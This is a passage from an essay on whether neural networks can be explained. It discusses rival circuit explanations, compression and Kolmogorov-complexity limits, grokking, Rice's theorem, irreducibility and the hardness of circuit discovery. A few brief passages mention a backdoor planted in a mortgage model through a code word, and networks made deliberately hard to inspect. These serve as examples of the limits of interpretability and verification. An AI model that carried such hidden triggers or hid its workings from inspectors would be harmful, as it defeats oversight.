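The third premise is true of the output probability but not of the network. Suppose a network sorts pictures into dogs, cars and cats, and for one photograph it computes scores of 3 for "dog" and 0 for each of the others. Softmax, the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, gives "dog" 91% at a temperature of 1. Scores of 0 for "dog" and −3 for each of the others also give 91%, since only the differences count. In the first case the network may have found signs of a dog, and in the second it may only have ruled out the car and the cat. As Seo says, the output doesn't distinguish these cases. But an engineer can cover the animal in the photograph and see whether the dog score falls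 or the other scores rise. She can also show the network a picture of a teapot, and if it works purely by elimination, it would give "dog" 91% again.

Some readings of an output are true in exactly the same cases. "The apple is not red" and "the apple is non-red", for example, are true of the same apples, so no test of the network's behavior could separate them. It is then hard to see what remains unexplained about the network. The fact that an output fits several readings also does not mean that the network makes several judgments at once.

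Seo argues that softmax turns every judgment into one about possibility. He is right that numbers don't express possibility just because they add up to 1, and that "we can draw a circle" is a judgment of possibility that involves no probability. But Kant held, in a passage Seo quotes, that modality adds nothing to the content of a judgment. Losing modality would therefore hide how firmly a network judges that there is a dog, but not the judgment itself.

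Seo's second argument starts from Kant's view that definitions of everyday things are never complete. One person may define gold by its color and weight, and another by its color alone. Seo reasons that without a complete definition, nobody can tell whether a machine has fully mastered a word, and concludes that words are ultimately unexplainable. The same argument would apply to people, who explain themselves to one another all the time with words they can't fully define.

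### When many explanations fit

Even when researchers can see and change all of a network's internals, several explanations may fit what they find. For example, the nine-number network from earlier computes exclusive or (XOR) on the staircase switches, so the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. A unit is "on" when its value is above zero. Unit A is on when at least one switch is up, and B is on when both are. One explanation is that the output is on when A is on and B is off. Another is that the output is on when exactly one of A and B is on. Both explanations give the right result for all four switch positions.

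The two explanations predict different outputs only when B is on and A is off, a combination the switches never produce. An experimenter can produce it by setting A to 0 and B to 1 directly. The output is then 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, which counts as off, so the first explanation is right.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations of a slightly larger network they had trained to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three units each, the network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can compute XOR alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's units as logical operations such as "and" and "or," and found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

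They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for units that could carry out its steps. They tested these matches with interventions, copying values from one run into another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, matching the network in 159 ways in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 with the method that starts from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations, perhaps because it left the network less spare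 capacity.

If these explanations really are equally good, the network has no single reason for its output that better tools could reveal. This differs from unexplainability in Yampolskiy's sense, which means that no accurate explanation is comprehensible. The difficulty here is that there are thousands of XOR explanations, each short enough to write on a card.

Some of these ties may come from the tests rather than the networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two units that both copy the input and an output that is on if either unit is on. Each unit is sufficient without the other, so there are two smallest circuits, and a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. But if an experimenter switches off one unit in the full network, the output stays correct, while a circuit with only that unit predicts that it won't. Only the circuit with both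 units passes every such test. It shows that the network has a backup, and each smaller circuit captures only part of that explanation.

Loose standards can also create ties. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be as complicated as researchers like. They even obtained a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and language models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the match came from the translation. Allowing only simple translations removes the problem, but they found no principled way to decide how simple a translation must be.

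Language models also have rival circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that one task can have several faithful circuits that share few connections. A large model has so many possible circuits that different ones are bound to add up to almost the same result, much as 1 + 6 and 3 + 4 both make 7. In Yavuz's two-step study, the 12 neurons changed the model's preferred answer for 28 questions. For 17 of these, the 12 included two groups that didn't overlap, each enough to change the answer on its own.

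Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and between repeated searches under the same conditions. Yet the connections found for rare tokens helped with common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. The extra connections were by-products of the search method, so it would be a mistake to ask what purpose they serve in the model. But when *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make when they look for circuits, the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

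### Rivals or different levels

A network's output, like the climate model's sea-level figure, can have true explanations at several levels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that no single level is the correct one, and that researchers should judge an explanation by how well it helps them understand, predict and control the network for a given purpose. On this view, explanations that seem to conflict may be compatible.

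The best evidence for this reply comes from networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour dial. Researchers first found that such networks place the two numbers on a circle and add their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) then described networks that instead take the midpoint between the two numbers and work out which slices of the circle it lies in. The clock method has to multiply, while the pizza method only needs absolute values. The method a network learns depends on the training settings, and some networks contain both.

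McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, showed that the clock and pizza methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Different groups of neurons each narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number that the sets have in common. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. McCracken and colleagues compare the two methods to programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. The two explanations agree at the abstract level, but whether a particular network multiplies or takes absolute values at the lower level is still a factual question.

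Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that explanations with different goals or levels of detail can coexist. They count two explanations as incompatible only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but differ about the algorithm or its location. Most of their XOR explanations are incompatible in this sense, so a difference in level of detail doesn't reconcile them. But the definition also covers cases like the two copying units, where explanations that give different locations are parts of one larger explanation.

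If two explanations fit equally well under every possible intervention, the tie would be harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities but predict the same motions. They suggest that having a unique explanation may not matter if people only want to predict and control a network. Physicists use whichever formulation suits the problem and still consider the orbits of the planets explained.

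## The argument that no short explanation can be fully accurate

The small XOR networks had thousands of short explanations each, but Yampolskiy argues that some decisions made by an advanced AI system would have none, because any account short enough to be useful would leave out something that mattered. He takes the proof from data compression, the study of how to store files in less space.

### Yampolskiy's compression argument

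Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that approves or refuses mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. The lender could report all hundred facts and every weight, but that would only copy the network. Even with a single layer of 50 hidden units, the copy would contain 5,101 numbers. The lender could instead name the one or two facts that counted most. Yampolskiy considers this inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and the network might have decided differently without them.

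His general argument has four steps:

1. A decision follows entirely from the input and the model, so one long string of digits can encode everything behind it.
2. A useful explanation must be simpler than this complete record but keep all the information relevant to the decision.
3. Such an explanation is a lossless compression of the record, like a zip file from which a computer can restore the original exactly.
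4. No method can losslessly shorten every string. Some decisions therefore have no explanation that is both accurate and simpler than the model.

The fourth step uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits (zeros and ones). The number of shorter strings, including the empty one, is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1, which is one too few to give each N-bit string its own shorter version. For N = 3, there are eight strings but only seven shorter ones. If a method gave all eight a shorter version, at least two would share the same one, and nobody could tell from it which original to restore.

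Few strings can be compressed by much. Fewer than 2ᴺ⁻⁹ strings are at least ten bits shorter than N bits, so fewer than one in 512 N-bit strings can be compressed by ten bits or more. The exceptions are strings with a pattern. A one-line program can print "01" a million times, so the Kolmogorov complexity of that string, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is tiny. The complexity of a record of two million coin flips is almost certainly close to two million bits.

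### From some strings to a trained network

Counting proves that some strings cannot be compressed, but not that the record behind any particular decision is one of them. Most strings have no pattern, so the argument would be strong if trained networks were like strings picked at random.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, calculated how accurate a short explanation of a random model can be. Suppose a coin flip determines the model's yes-or-no answer for each combination of 20 yes-or-no facts, which makes a table of 1,048,576 answers. For almost every such table, any explanation below a certain length gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. Rao puts that length at nearly the length of the whole table. The counting in the proof supports only about 18% of the table's length, which is still about 189,000 bits.

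No training procedure could learn a random table from examples, because the answers it had seen would carry no information about the rest. A mortgage network that does well on new applicants must therefore have learned some pattern, but that pattern may still be too long for a person to follow.

Rao also proves that an explanation matching a model on every input cannot have a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model. This is true almost by definition, since a program that gives all of the model's outputs is a program for the model. The limit is the length of the model's shortest program, not the size of its weights file, so a network with billions of weights could in principle have a one-page program.

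In the second step of his argument, Yampolskiy requires an explanation to keep all the information relevant to the decision, but he then mistakenly treats this as all the information in the model. Suppose the mortgage network refuses anyone whose score is below zero. One applicant's debts take off 6 points and her missed payments take off 4. If an engineer can show that the other 98 facts can add at most 7 points in total, her score is at most −6 − 4 + 7 = −3. The lender can then tell her that her debts and missed payments ruled out approval, whatever the rest of her application contained. This explanation is short and entirely true. It answers her question about why she was refused, though it would not let anyone reconstruct the network or predict another applicant's result.

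If the other facts could have added 12 points, the two main facts would not have determined the decision, and Yampolskiy's complaint would be fair. In a real network the facts also interact, so finding the most that the other facts could change the score takes more than adding up points. Whether a decision has a short, accurate explanation therefore depends on the case and can't be deduced from the pigeonhole principle.

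Rao similarly finds that an explanation that only has to hold near one input can be much shorter than one that holds everywhere. The proof works when the inputs are so similar that the output barely changes. For a wider range, Rao divides the inputs into small regions but doesn't count the space needed to store an answer for each.

Yampolskiy has since described the result more cautiously. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list unexplainability as not proven and note that the original argument did not specify how to measure accuracy. They also write that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the whole computation that produced it, or an equivalent. If so, any omission makes an explanation inaccurate, and it follows by definition, without the pigeonhole argument, that no short explanation can be fully accurate.

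Yampolskiy considers avoiding the problem by having an AI make only decisions it can explain, but he advises against this because the AI would sometimes have to pass up the best decision. It would have to do so only if the best decision had no short explanation, which the compression argument was supposed to show.

### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

A newer result does not depend on treating the model as a random string. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

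1. The AI works in a complex environment, meaning that the right outputs are hard to derive from the inputs.
2. The AI performs well.
3. People can interpret the explanation of the AI.
4. The explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behavior.

The argument describes an AI by the probability Q(y|x) that the AI gives to each possible output y for an input x. This description covers chatbots, image generators and programs that involve no chance. It can also cover a network's internals, if one counts the activations as part of the output.

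The measure of performance is log perplexity, −log₂ Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability the AI gives to the right output y for input x. Lower scores are better. An AI that gives the right output a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits, and one that is certain of it scores 0.

An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. A label such as "Model 7" fails this test, even if it identifies only one AI, because the interpreter could not calculate any probabilities from it.

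Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use only one of its requirements, that the explanation be short. They estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading a model with a billion 16-bit weights would take four years, and reading one with a trillion would take about 4,000.

The complexity of the environment is the average of C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that turns an input x into its right output y. Suzuki and Wang rejected the more obvious choice, the complexity of the rule that generates the right outputs. They show that this rule can be extremely complex even when a very simple AI performs almost perfectly. For example, the rule might differ from the simple AI only by a tiny shift of probability toward one output that takes a very long program to describe.

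For a computer that works in bits, the theorem is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where |e| is the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behavior on input x, and L is the maximum number of bits per character (7 for plain English text). The constant c is the same for every AI, input and output. In the proof it is negative, so it only weakens the bound. Averaging both sides over the inputs and their right outputs gives the general form: expected log perplexity plus the expected length of the explanation is at least the expected complexity, apart from the logarithmic term and the constant.

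The proof uses the explanation to help specify the right answer. Anyone with the explanation can calculate the probability of every possible answer. They can then give each answer a slice of the line from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability, and identify an answer by a binary fraction inside its slice. If "cat" has a probability of 1/2 and "dog" and "fish" have 1/4 each, "fish" takes up the slice from 3/4 to 1. The two bits 11 identify it, since 0.11 in binary is 3/4. In general, the right answer needs about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, plus at most four.

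The interpreter, the explanation and these few bits together make a program that turns x into y. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that does this, so this program can't be shorter than C(y|x). The logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and c covers the interpreter and other fixed parts.

Suppose the right answer to a prompt is 1,000 characters long, and the shortest program that derives it from the prompt has 2,000 bits. If we ignore c, the theorem gives these minimum lengths:

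| Probability the AI gives the right answer | Log perplexity | Minimum length of a completely faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 2,000 bits | None |
| 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 500 bits | About 1,479 bits, or 211 characters |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | About 1,977 bits, or 282 characters |

Each bit of improvement in the AI's performance adds about one bit to the minimum length.

### How large the bound can get

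A minimum of 282 characters would not stop anyone from understanding an explanation. For a single prompt, a program can always produce the answer by containing its full text, so C(y|x) is at most slightly more than the answer's length. The theorem can therefore never require an explanation much longer than 1,000 characters for a 1,000-character answer. A complete account of how a chatbot distributes probability over all possible replies might need to be far longer, but the theorem doesn't show this.

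Randomness doesn't raise the bound either. Suppose the task is to name the result of 1,000 coin flips. A typical sequence has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even the best AI can give it a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is a log perplexity of 1,000 bits. The two cancel out, so the theorem allows the very short explanation that all sequences are equally likely.

Suzuki and Wang give an example in which the bound does rule out a short, completely faithful explanation. In it, the right answer is always the same patternless string, and a perfect AI is certain of it, so any such explanation must contain the string in some form. The theorem therefore matters to the extent that an AI has learned things that do not follow from any shorter rule.

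Suppose a model has learned 10,000 phone numbers, each with seven random digits. The answer to a question about one person's number has only 23 bits, few enough for the constant c to cancel them out. But if a single prompt asks for all 10,000 numbers, the right answer has 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. Ignoring c, a completely faithful explanation of the model must have at least about 33,000 characters. If a model had learned a billion bits of such facts, a completely faithful explanation would take at least three months of nonstop reading.

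The theorem thus gives good reason to think that nobody could take in a complete account of a model that stores enough arbitrary facts. Nobody could take in all of a printed phone book either, but anyone can understand how a phone book works.

The inequality holds for each prompt separately, so critics would be only partly right to object that the theorem is about a model's whole behavior and has no bearing on why it gave one particular output. But even for one prompt, a completely faithful explanation must give the probability of every possible reply, including replies the model almost never produces. Someone who asks why the model gave a certain phone number only needs to learn that it had stored this number with this name, and the theorem sets no minimum length for an answer like that.

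The theorem also takes little account of what readers already know. If the interpreter contained an encyclopedia, an explanation could refer to its entries and be much shorter, but c would become more negative by at least the length of the encyclopedia. Explanations between people depend heavily on shared knowledge. For example, "The lamp is lit because one switch is up and the other is down" is short because the listener already knows about lamps and switches.

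Nobody can calculate the bound for a real chatbot, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string and Suzuki and Wang don't give a value for c. They hypothesize that the environments of large models are complex enough for the theorem to matter. Their reason is that programs could not generate good text until language models became large.

### A network that reduces to a short formula

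Experiments can test how much of a network's behavior comes from a short rule and how much from stored facts. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to do clock arithmetic on a dial that runs from 0 to 112, where 55 + 71 = 13. The network has roughly 227,000 weights, and they trained it on only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

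Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to add by rotation:

1. It places each number at an angle on a circle. With the setting k, which is the number of times the dial winds around the circle, the number a has the angle 2πka/113.
2. It combines the two angles using school trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. It compares the combined angle with the angle of each possible answer c, which gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1.
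4. It adds up the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For 55 + 71 with k = 14, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but 21 scores 0.998. If all five values of k count equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores only 1.40.

To test this account, the researchers gave each of the five values its own strength and compared the formula with the network's scores for every sum and every possible answer. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing those scores with the formula's cut the error to about a fifth. The network performed much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five values from its scores, but better when they removed everything except those five.

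The formula is not a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition, because it misses 5% of the variation. But the missing 5% did not help the network add. In any case, the theorem does not rule out a short, completely faithful explanation here, because addition is a simple environment.

If the interpreter can run programs, the program that trained the network, together with its starting random numbers, is a short and completely faithful explanation. Anyone who reran it in exactly the same way would get all 227,000 weights and could calculate every output from them. But a reader would not learn from the program that the network adds by rotating around a circle. The formula shows this, so it explains more even though it is less faithful.

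During the first 1,400 rounds of training, the network memorized the sums it saw, much as the imagined model memorized phone numbers. Over the next 8,000 rounds, it developed the rotation method but still did badly on new sums. Then the memorized answers faded, and the network's accuracy on new sums suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a move from "rote memorization to principled understanding."

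Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The rotation method solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does, and their networks never switched to it without weight decay or a similar pressure. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), other researchers later explained grokking as a competition between the two solutions. They correctly predicted that a network trained further on too few examples can go back to memorizing. Training can therefore push a network away from the patternless strings that Yampolskiy's argument depends on, at least when the task has a short rule to find.

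*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the network's layer of 512 hidden units contributes, but not how the units do the trigonometry. A follow-up study listed such a layer's output for every pair of inputs, but the list, though accurate, was no shorter than the behavior it described. *Modular addition without black-boxes* proposes that the units carry out numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of many thin strips.

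The rotation method is called the "clock" method, and some networks learn the "pizza" method instead. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, notes that the wave-based account applies only to addition on a dial. Researchers can explain these algorithms better than they can explain how training produces them, and *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls closing that gap an open problem.

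Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one simple skill, and they expected larger models to have many more circuits. Their network shows that a model with many weights can still have a short explanation, but it can't show how much of a language model would reduce to rules in the same way.

### Whether an explanation has to be 100% accurate

Scientific explanations rarely meet the standard that Yampolskiy sets. The textbook formula for a pendulum gives the time of each swing from the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity. It leaves out the width of the swing, which makes it wrong by about 0.2% when the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side. Physicists still accept it as an explanation of why long pendulums swing slowly, because it includes the factor responsible, length, and they know roughly how large an error to expect.

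Yampolskiy would not accept this for AI. He writes that there is "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it." Suzuki and Wang conclude nearly the opposite from their theorem, and advise researchers to stop aiming for complete faithfulness and to explain the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use. Their theorem does not limit how good such partial explanations can be, and they leave that question for future work.

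Yampolskiy's worry is justified when an explanation leaves out something important. Suppose the mortgage network follows a sensible rule for all but one application in 100,000, but approves any application that contains a code word planted by a fraudster. An explanation that gives only the sensible rule would match 99.999% of the decisions but omit what the lender most needs to know. Rao distinguishes between an explanation's average error, which is tiny in this case, and its worst error, which is as large as it can be.

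A percentage is therefore little help in judging an explanation unless someone also knows which cases the explanation gets wrong. Nanda and colleagues could find those cases by running all 12,769 sums. A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could run, so its engineers would have to find the code word some other way.

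## Arguments from the limits of computation

Engineers looking for a planted code word in a mortgage network would like a program that could examine any AI system and report whether it ever misbehaves. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s why no such program can be right about every system. Some writers on AI use this result, or related ideas about the limits of computation, to argue that AI systems will never be fully understood.

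### Rice's theorem

Suppose someone had a checker that could take any loan program and correctly report whether there is any application it would approve. Now take an arbitrary program P, and write a loan program that first runs P, whatever application it receives, and then approves the loan. If P eventually finishes, the loan program approves everyone. If P runs forever, it approves nobody. The checker's verdict on the loan program would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P. (If one could, somebody could write a program that asks it about itself and then does the opposite.)

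Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property, if the property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't. One such property is approving at least one application. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is less than 1,000 lines long, because that depends on how the program is written, and a checker can count the lines.

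*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI by treating a model as a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory. It follows that no procedure can tell, for every model, whether a judge would accept the model's outputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also relies on the theorem. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that limits of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. They include unexplainability among these limits, but note that the argument for it treats an explanation as a proof.

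The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that it does not rule out an answer about one particular program. Engineers can also require programs to be written in a restricted form that makes checking possible.

A fixed network also isn't a Turing machine. If it accepts prompts only up to a certain length, there are finitely many prompts, and the network handles each in a fixed number of steps. A program could run them all and report whether any output contains a code word. This would take absurdly long for a language model, but the question is decidable. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves a version of this for transformers that read a text and answer yes or no. For some idealized transformers that accept texts of any length, no procedure can always tell whether any text gets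 a yes. If the length is limited, a procedure exists for every such transformer, though it may be very slow. Limiting the number of digits in the arithmetic also makes the question decidable for some of them. According to *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025), both restrictions are common in practice, and either one makes the question decidable for state space models, another type of language model.

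An AI agent can save notes to a file, read them later and run other programs. With unlimited storage, a suitable fixed network could carry out any computation this way, so Rice's theorem does apply to such agents as a class. If a user asks an agent to run a program P and report when it finishes, knowing whether it will ever report requires knowing whether P ever finishes. Real storage is finite, which makes the agent's behavior decidable in principle, but one terabyte has 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible states, too many for anyone to go through.

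Even for these agents, Rice's theorem is about what a system would do on inputs nobody has tried. Someone who asks why an agent gave a particular answer is asking about a run that has already ended and left a finite number of steps to examine. The theorem therefore seriously limits guarantees about future behavior, but it has little bearing on explanations of outputs.

### Computational irreducibility

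Astronomers can easily calculate a planet's position next year because they have a formula and don't need to follow the planet day by day. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science*, he explains that predicting such a system's behavior takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through, even for someone who knows its rules and starting state exactly.

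Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a line of cells, each 0 or 1, which all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors, which allows 256 rules. Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbors were 1. A solid block of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end with every step, so anyone can calculate that a block of 1,001 will shrink to 201 after 400 steps.

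Rule 110 is hardly more complicated. A 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbor, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbors are 1. Starting from a single 1, it produces these rows:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

Finding the middle cell of the millionth row seems to require working out the rows before it. With the right starting row, rule 110 can do any calculation that a computer can. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of no other rule among the 256 that had been proved irreducible. This limit differs from the one in the compression argument, because the millionth row takes a lot of computation to produce even though its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. The rule,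 the starting cell and the number of steps specify it completely.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, applies irreducibility to neural networks in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of a spontaneous order, such as a market, which results from human action but not from human design. Ball writes that neural networks are "not so much designed as they are grown," by a search for whatever works. He considers such orders almost always inscrutable, and says that one way to express this is to call them computationally irreducible. He therefore expects that neural networks will never be perfectly explainable, and warns that laws demanding perfect explainability are unlikely to age well.

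Ball quotes Wolfram's 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, in which Wolfram trained very simple systems, similar to cellular automata, by making random changes and keeping those that helped. The systems learned their tasks, but his pictures of what they were doing looked very complicated. Wolfram compares such learning to building a wall out of stones that happen to be lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those were the stones available. He concludes that a learning system has to give up some of its power to be understandable.

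The fact that nobody designed a system is a weak reason to think it is irreducible. Nobody designed the clock-arithmetic network that Nanda and colleagues studied, yet its behavior reduced almost entirely to a short formula. Wolfram showed only that his trained systems look irreducible, not that they are. In *A New Kind of Science*, he writes that he "strongly" suspects that most complex-looking behavior is irreducible, but he also mentions a class of systems whose behavior only looks complex.

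### Whether an explanation needs a shortcut

If large networks are nevertheless irreducible, nobody can predict an output with much less work than running the network. But people who ask for an explanation usually have the output already, and running the network again is easy compared with explaining what it did.

A system without shortcuts can also have regularities that are easy to explain. In the table for rule 110, the pattern grows by exactly one cell per step, so after a million steps it will be 1,000,001 cells wide. This happens because the 0 just to the left of the pattern always copies the 1 beside it, while the 1 at the right-hand end always has a 0 beside it and so never changes. But to learn why one particular cell in the middle is 0, someone might have to follow its whole history.

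Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such regularities systematically. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that predicted the blocks without tracking the cells inside them. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces rows that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which runs of 1s steadily shrink. This works because under rule 146 three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row.

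These results don't show that every irreducible system has a useful summary. No one has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. For rule 110, the summary with the simplest behavior was trivial: the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row. For 16 rules, including the well-known rule 30, the search failed, and Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

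Wolfram describes an "important loophole" in his conclusion, in a passage that Ball does not quote. Every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, and Wolfram thinks that the laws of nature describe such pockets. A gas, for example, behaves smoothly as a whole even though the motions of its single molecules are hopelessly complicated. He doubts that the pockets in a learning system will reveal anything about how it processes information. They did so in at least the clock-arithmetic network, where the formula describes how the network adds.

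Whether irreducibility prevents an explanation therefore depends on the question. The pattern of Wolfram's wall may have no explanation beyond the stones themselves, but a mason could still explain why the wall stands. A researcher might be able to explain why a model said that Richard Feynman was born in New York, but not why it scored "Queens" slightly above "New York City." The difference in scores may result from a great many tiny contributions that can't be summarized.

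### The cost of finding a circuit

An explanation can also be short and clear but take too long to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the size of a network. Their networks were built from layers of simple units, like the nine-number example. Transformers contain such layers, so the results also matter for finding circuits among a language model's neurons.

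One of their problems is to find a circuit, of at most a given size, that by itself produces the network's output for one input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but 100 neurons can form about 10³⁰ different sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to a large family of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and that an efficient method for solving it would also work for all the others. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. It was still unproved in November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

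In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, and that Lean had verified the result. The hypothesis was that the work needed to solve a classic NP-complete problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size, but NP-completeness does not depend on it. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method amounts to trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory, so it does not help in practice.

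Adolfi and colleagues obtained results for many such problems, including these:

| What someone wants to find | For one input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the same output by itself | NP-complete | Harder still, unless two standard conjectures fail |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
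| A limited number of neurons whose values, copied from another run, reproduce that run's output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| A circuit of any size that gives the same output, and one neuron it can't do without | Feasible | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one given set of inputs and not to another | Feasible | Unknown |

The hard problems remain hard even for shallow networks. For the first three, no efficient method can guarantee a solution within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

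Explanations like the mortgage applicant's, in which a few facts settle the decision whatever the others are, can also be hard to compute. Finding such a set of facts of a given size is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even for a network with only one hidden layer.

The feasible circuit problem in the table requires much less. An engineer can remove neurons one by one until the output changes. The neurons left just before that change form a working circuit, and the last one removed is essential to it. In the nine-number network, with one switch up and the other down, removing B leaves the output at 1, and then removing A changes it to 0. So A is essential, and it forms a working circuit alone.

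But this circuit works only for some inputs. With both switches up, A alone gives 2, while the whole network gives 0. Adolfi and colleagues think that the difference between working for one input and working for every input partly explains why circuits that pass researchers' tests often fail elsewhere. They note that a popular automated method also removes one component at a time, and suggest that it succeeds because it solves the easier problem. The circuits it finds may include many unnecessary neurons.

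### Worst cases and trained networks

A proof that a problem is NP-complete shows that no efficient method solves every case, assuming P ≠ NP, but many cases may still be easy. Logic-puzzle solvers routinely handle large practical cases of NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit problems into a form these solvers can use.

Training might produce networks that are easier to analyze than the worst cases. For instance, if a network has many circuits that do the same job, a rough search is more likely to find one. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence is against it, because current methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behavior. These failures could also be the fault of the methods. Nanda and colleagues explained a network without finding its smallest circuit. Someone could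 also deliberately make a network hard to inspect, since cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, some properties can be hidden from every efficient inspector.

### How strong each limit is

Where Rice's theorem applies, it supports the strongest grade, "impossible for anyone," but it only rules out a general method for judging all programs. Irreducibility would put some explanations beyond human minds but not beyond every mind, since one able to take in the whole computation could still follow why each step led to the next. The results on circuits imply that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient observer could always find the smallest circuit. For a particular trained network, finding a circuit may require too much computation, or nobody may have done it yet.

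## Whether human concepts can capture what a model has learned

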